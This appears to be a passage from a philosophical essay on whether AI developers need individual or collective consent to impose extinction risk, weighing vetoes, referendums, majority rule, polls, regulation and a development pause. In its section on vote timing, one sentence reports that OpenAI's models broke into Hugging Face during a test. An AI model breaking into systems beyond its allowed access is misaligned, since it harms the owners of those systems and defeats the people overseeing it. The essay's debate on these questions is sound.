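Giving every affected person a veto would stop even popular projects. Suppose a railway needs the agreement of 1,000 households along its route, and each independently has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that they all agree is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Some households might also refuse just to get more money, since any one of them could block the whole line.

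The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single patient with no medical training can veto some treatments over the objections of many expert physicians. This works because the treatment concerns only her body, and other patients can still accept it. But one household's refusal would deprive all the others of the railway.

Häggström thinks the closest comparison to releasing superhuman AI may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change. Wong concludes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that it is practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, because many of them aren't born yet, scientists know too little about the effects to inform the rest, and people can't opt out of some of the schemes. Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines, researchers should consult those affected and ideally obtain their consent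 "wherever possible". Read literally, this requirement is weakest for the projects that endanger the most people, since consent is hardest to get for those projects.

The dilemma is a good reason not to give everyone a veto over railways, but a weaker one when the risk is extinction. A rule that required unanimity only for projects with a serious chance of killing everyone would have prevented very little progress so far, because such projects have been so rare. Häggström mentions one precedent, the first atomic test. A developer could fairly answer that this rule is just a ban on the most advanced AI, but a ban on one kind of project is much easier to defend than a ban on progress in general.

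Some people's refusals may also carry less weight than others'. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that a refusal of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) can be overridden when the people refusing are the main source of the emissions behind the climate crisis. A developer can't use this argument against the farmer, who did nothing to cause the diseases that AI might cure. It works better against developers who refuse a pause, since they created much of the danger that the pause would reduce.

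### What voters would have to decide

Häggström concludes that AI companies should not proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". He expects AI to upset every part of the labour market and transform society even if it kills nobody. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and wrote that the world had neither such elections nor such voters in August 2025.

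Samuel reaches a similar view in her Vox article, drawing on an old Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all." *AGI and Democracy* (2024), an essay from Harvard's Ash Center, calls for "A Democratic Greenlight, Not Just Guardrails". The green light would be a public decision that companies may build AI at all, in addition to rules about how they may build it.

An ordinary election would rarely produce a decision specifically about AI risk. A voter who prefers one party's health policy and another's AI policy has to choose between them. If she chooses on health, nobody can learn from her vote what she thinks about AI.

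A referendum would separate the two issues. Steven Boykey Sidley calls for a public vote in his Daily Maverick column, but admits that he has "no idea what you would even ask on the ballot paper". If the question were whether AI development should continue, people who want better translation software and people who want superintelligence as soon as possible would both vote yes. A question about accepting a 2% chance of extinction would be clearer, but nobody can measure that chance, so nobody could tell whether a given model fell within the limit voters had approved.

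Hansson also objects that informed consent focuses on whether people accept a finished proposal, when they should help develop the alternatives. If voters could choose between a race, a slower programme and a ban, they might well pick the slower programme, but a yes-or-no vote on the race would not include that option.

The vote would also have to come early enough. Wong reports a worry that geoengineering research creates an "institutional momentum" towards using the results. Similarly, a company that had spent $100 billion on a model before the referendum would campaign hard for a yes vote. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a vote on releasing them would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

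Voters might also know too little. A citizens' assembly would address this by drawing perhaps 100 people by lot and giving them several months to question experts before they recommended a policy. They would know more than most voters, though they might defer to whichever experts they found most convincing. Their recommendation could sensibly guide a government, but being drawn by lot would give them no more authority to waive the farmer's rights than other strangers have.

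### Why a majority can be right without giving permission

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a central defence of democracy rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which describes when majorities find the right answer. If each voter decides independently and has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 will almost always be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply if voters all rely on the same newspaper, because their decisions are then not independent.

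So whether the theorem favours a public vote on AI depends on how well people can judge a technology without precedent. Even if they judge it well, the theorem shows only that the majority is probably correct. Häggström's three passengers might vote two to one to jump the bridge, and the majority might be right that the car will clear the gap, but the third passenger still hasn't agreed to risk her life. The dispute over AI is also partly about what people want rather than about facts. A dying patient and a healthy child's parents could agree on every probability and still want different launch dates.

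Nozick's objection to majorities follows from his view that a group has only the rights its members transferred to it. A majority could acquire a right to endanger the third passenger if individuals had rights to do something whenever 51 percent, or 85 percent, of the others agreed, but Nozick writes that "no individual's rights are of this form."

If the third passenger authorised the other two to decide for her, their vote would count as her consent. Nozick's satire shows what this would take for a whole society. Each person sells shares in himself, which give others a say in which drugs he uses, how much tax he pays and whether he fights in a war. The farmer has never sold anyone a say in whether she lives, so other people's votes don't count as her consent to a risk of death.

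Nozick would also reject Samuel's proverb. He thinks that when a decision is someone's to make, she may make it alone even if it changes other people's lives. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. The musicians in Arturo Toscanini's orchestra depended on him for their good jobs, but they had no right to vote on whether he retired.

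This doesn't help developers, because Nozick excludes acts that violate other people's rights, such as killing them. If exposing the farmer to a serious risk of death violates her rights, the developer can't make that decision alone. On Nozick's view, she has no right to vote on what AI companies do within their own rights, but she can refuse the danger to her life, which is a stronger power than a vote.

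Supporters of majority rule reply that a company either releases the model or doesn't, everyone has to live with the outcome, and a veto lets one person decide for all the rest. In their view, a fair vote treats people as equals when they disagree about a decision they can't make separately, so the losers should accept the result. Most people think about the airport this way. But if this argument works, it justifies the majority's authority without showing that the losers consented, and it is least persuasive when the losers may die as a result.

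Wong distinguishes the political legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification that people owe to each individual on whom they impose a risk. A decision can be legitimate in general and still lack this justification. A fair vote might therefore give AI developers political legitimacy, but they would still owe the outvoted farmer a reason for endangering her. Wong notes that philosophers have proposed "group consent" as another kind of consent, but that it remains controversial, particularly as to what would justify it.

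Locke gave majorities more authority than Nozick does, because he thought people who form a political community agree to be bound by its majority. He still held that nobody can give a government more power over his life than he has himself. But because an army needs obedience to preserve the community, he accepted that a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, though not to hand over a penny. A government facing a disaster that only AI could prevent might claim similar authority over its citizens' lives. Claiming that authority for the sake of faster economic growth would be much harder.

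### Outvoted minorities and people without a vote

If five billion people voted in a worldwide referendum and 60% accepted the risk, two billion would have refused it. The majority needn't share the gains with them. Nozick argues that poorer voters don't vote themselves the money of the rich because the top 49% can always outbid the bottom 49% for the support of the 2% in the middle. Likewise, if 49% of voters expected to profit from AI, they would only have to promise a share to another 2%, which could leave the remaining 49% with the risk and none of the money.

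No country could hold such a referendum on its own. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which together have about 1.7 billion people. Even free and well-informed votes in both countries would leave out 6.3 billion others. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a few countries" or by a few billionaires, the Daily Maverick reports. Malawians couldn't vote to let a company endanger people in Ohio, and for the same reason Americans can't vote away the farmer's rights if she lives in Malawi.

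Governments might sign a treaty that accepted the risk on certain conditions. A treaty signed by every government would be far better than the present situation, in which, according to Tristan Harris, six people are in effect deciding for eight billion. Poorer countries could bargain for safety measures and a share of the profits. But many governments never won a free election, and rich countries might get some signatures by threatening to cut aid. A farmer whose ruler signed under such a threat would have had no part in the decision.

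### What people tell pollsters

The best-known public demand for collective consent is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* puts their number at over 50,000.

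FLI released a national US poll with the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives three results:

- 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.
- 73% supported robust regulation.
- 5% supported the current state of affairs, which FLI describes as unregulated development.

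These figures are a year old and come from an organisation that wants a prohibition. Hardin's announcement gives the percentages but not the number of people interviewed, the dates of the interviews or the wording of the questions. Wording can matter a great deal, since a question that mentions extinction will probably get different answers from one that mentions cures for cancer.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, also reads too much into the results when he says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who didn't choose the status quo, so it may include people who want rapid development with a few rules, and perhaps people with no opinion. The 64% is a better measure of opposition. His colleague Anthony Aguirre says that FLI asked "humanity" whether what the companies are doing is acceptable, but the poll covered only Americans, who are about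 4% of humanity.

Suppose a better poll found the opposite, with 80% of people in some country wanting superintelligence as soon as possible. That wouldn't be consent, though a developer might call it strong public buy-in, a phrase the statement doesn't define. A survey of 2,000 people can estimate the opinion of a country of 340 million to within about two percentage points, but the other people in that country haven't said anything. The people surveyed have told a stranger what they think of a policy. They have no reason to think that their answers permit a company to do anything, so they haven't consented on either Raz's or Simmons's account of consent.

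Polls are usually anonymous, so if answering yes waived a respondent's right, nobody could later tell who still had that right, and she would have no way to take her answer back. Elections use secret ballots too, but the law sets the effect of the result in advance, while no law gives a poll any effect.

Opponents of AI need less from polls than developers do, because outsiders have a right against serious risks unless they waive it. Opponents therefore don't have to show that most people object. They can still use polls as evidence against the claim that any sensible person would accept AI's risks. The 50,000 signatures are stronger than poll answers in one respect, because the signatories put their own names to a public demand, so a developer can know that those particular people don't consent.

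### Rules for AI companies and permission to build AI

Governments acted on AI in 2026, mostly by adding safeguards. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. New York's safety law for frontier developers takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models include demanding information from their makers and restricting a model's sale.

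None of these measures gives companies permission to impose a risk of extinction. They only regulate how companies behave if they build frontier AI. Of the three, European regulators' powers come closest to a power to decide whether a model may be sold. But a regulator that hasn't yet stopped a model may lack the evidence or staff to do so, so its inaction doesn't amount to approval.

Under a licence, by contrast, the government would authorise a risk in law, with parliament setting a maximum and an agency certifying that a model stayed below it. This might be a great improvement, because somebody outside the company would have checked its claims. But the objections about outvoted citizens and foreigners would still apply. The White House accord is even further from everyone's consent, since its signatories included the companies but not the farmer.

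### Innovation without permission

Defenders of AI companies can reply that innovators have never needed anyone's consent. Nobody asked the public to approve agriculture, the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and most people today are glad of all three. If progress had required a vote, the public might have rejected much of it out of fear or lack of imagination.

Samuel answers that consulting the public was very difficult before mass communication, and that these inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity. She accepts that voters shouldn't settle the technical details of AI policy, but argues that they can say whether the government should enforce safety standards before a catastrophe or only punish companies afterwards, and whether some kinds of AI shouldn't exist at all. She points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as treaties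 on technologies with comparable dangers.

Samuel's examples are better evidence that people can control a technology than that they seek public consent for it. Governments agreed on the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, more than twenty years after the first atomic bombs, and no country held a worldwide vote on whether to build the bombs. Researchers themselves organised the 1970s moratorium on certain DNA experiments, which Samuel also cites. These cases refute the claim that nobody can restrain a technology, but they also show that people have often done so without asking the whole public. This raises the question of whether a pause in AI development would need consent as well.

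### Whether a pause needs consent too

A pause in AI development could delay cures, and nobody has asked the patients who would die waiting for them. A defender of AI development can argue that if developers need people's consent to endanger them, governments also need these patients' consent to impose a pause.

On Nozick's theory, a government can stop a high-risk activity without unanimous support, but it can't permit one on behalf of people who refuse. He holds that anyone may stop such an activity in self-defence, whatever the majority thinks, so people who hand this right to a government give it a power that each of them already had. But each person can waive only her own rights, so a developer needs permission from everyone he seriously endangers.

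In *Chance, consent, and COVID-19*, Doody considers a similar defence of lockdowns. The Australian state of Victoria spent 262 days under lockdown during the pandemic, and critics said this violated people's rights to move and assemble freely. One reply is that nobody has a right to expose others to a significant risk of grievous harm, so banning such exposure violates no right.

Critics can answer that people who knowingly gather in a bar have waived their rights not to be infected by each other. Doody thinks this fails because in any realistic case some third parties will have waived nothing, such as a relative whom one of the drinkers later infects. The subscriber and her chatbot company resemble the people in the bar, and the farmer resembles the relative. A pause would also restrict far fewer people than a lockdown, since only a few companies can train a frontier model.

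The patient isn't endangering anyone, though, and he may die because of the pause. The usual answer is that endangering a person is worse than withholding a benefit from her. A man with two healthy kidneys doesn't violate a stranger's rights by keeping both, even if the stranger will die without one. Likewise, an AI company doesn't violate the patient's rights by giving up its research.

But a government that imposes a pause stops someone else from providing a benefit, which goes further than withholding one of its own. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns can't defend himself by saying that he merely failed to help, and many people would say that he killed the swimmer. This is the best version of the objection, and it succeeds if the research is harmless.

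Suppose instead the lifeguard can reach the drowning man only by driving a speedboat through a crowd of other swimmers. A police officer may stop him, because the drowning man's need doesn't entitle the lifeguard to run people over. A pause on frontier AI is like stopping the speedboat if the AI carries a serious risk of killing everyone, but more like holding back a lifeguard who endangers no one if the risk is negligible. So the objection depends on the size of the risk, which experts dispute, and it doesn't justify banning medical software that endangers nobody.

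Some philosophers think that harming someone is no worse in itself than failing to help. In 1975 James Rachels imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. A second man plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. Rachels thought the second man was just as bad as the first, and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. Others reply that he made both men so wicked that the difference is hard to see, and that it can be seen when someone must choose between killing one person and failing to save another.

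Anyone who agrees with Rachels has to count the deaths from pausing AI as well as the deaths from launching it. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths from the day of its launch, the deaths during a one-year pause would amount to a little under 0.8% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI could prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

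The patient could object that comparing expected deaths treats him as a number, and the farmer could say the same if the comparison supported a launch. Someone who decides by that comparison doesn't need consent for either course. He may conclude that a launch is justified, but he can't also claim that the people it endangers have consented to it.
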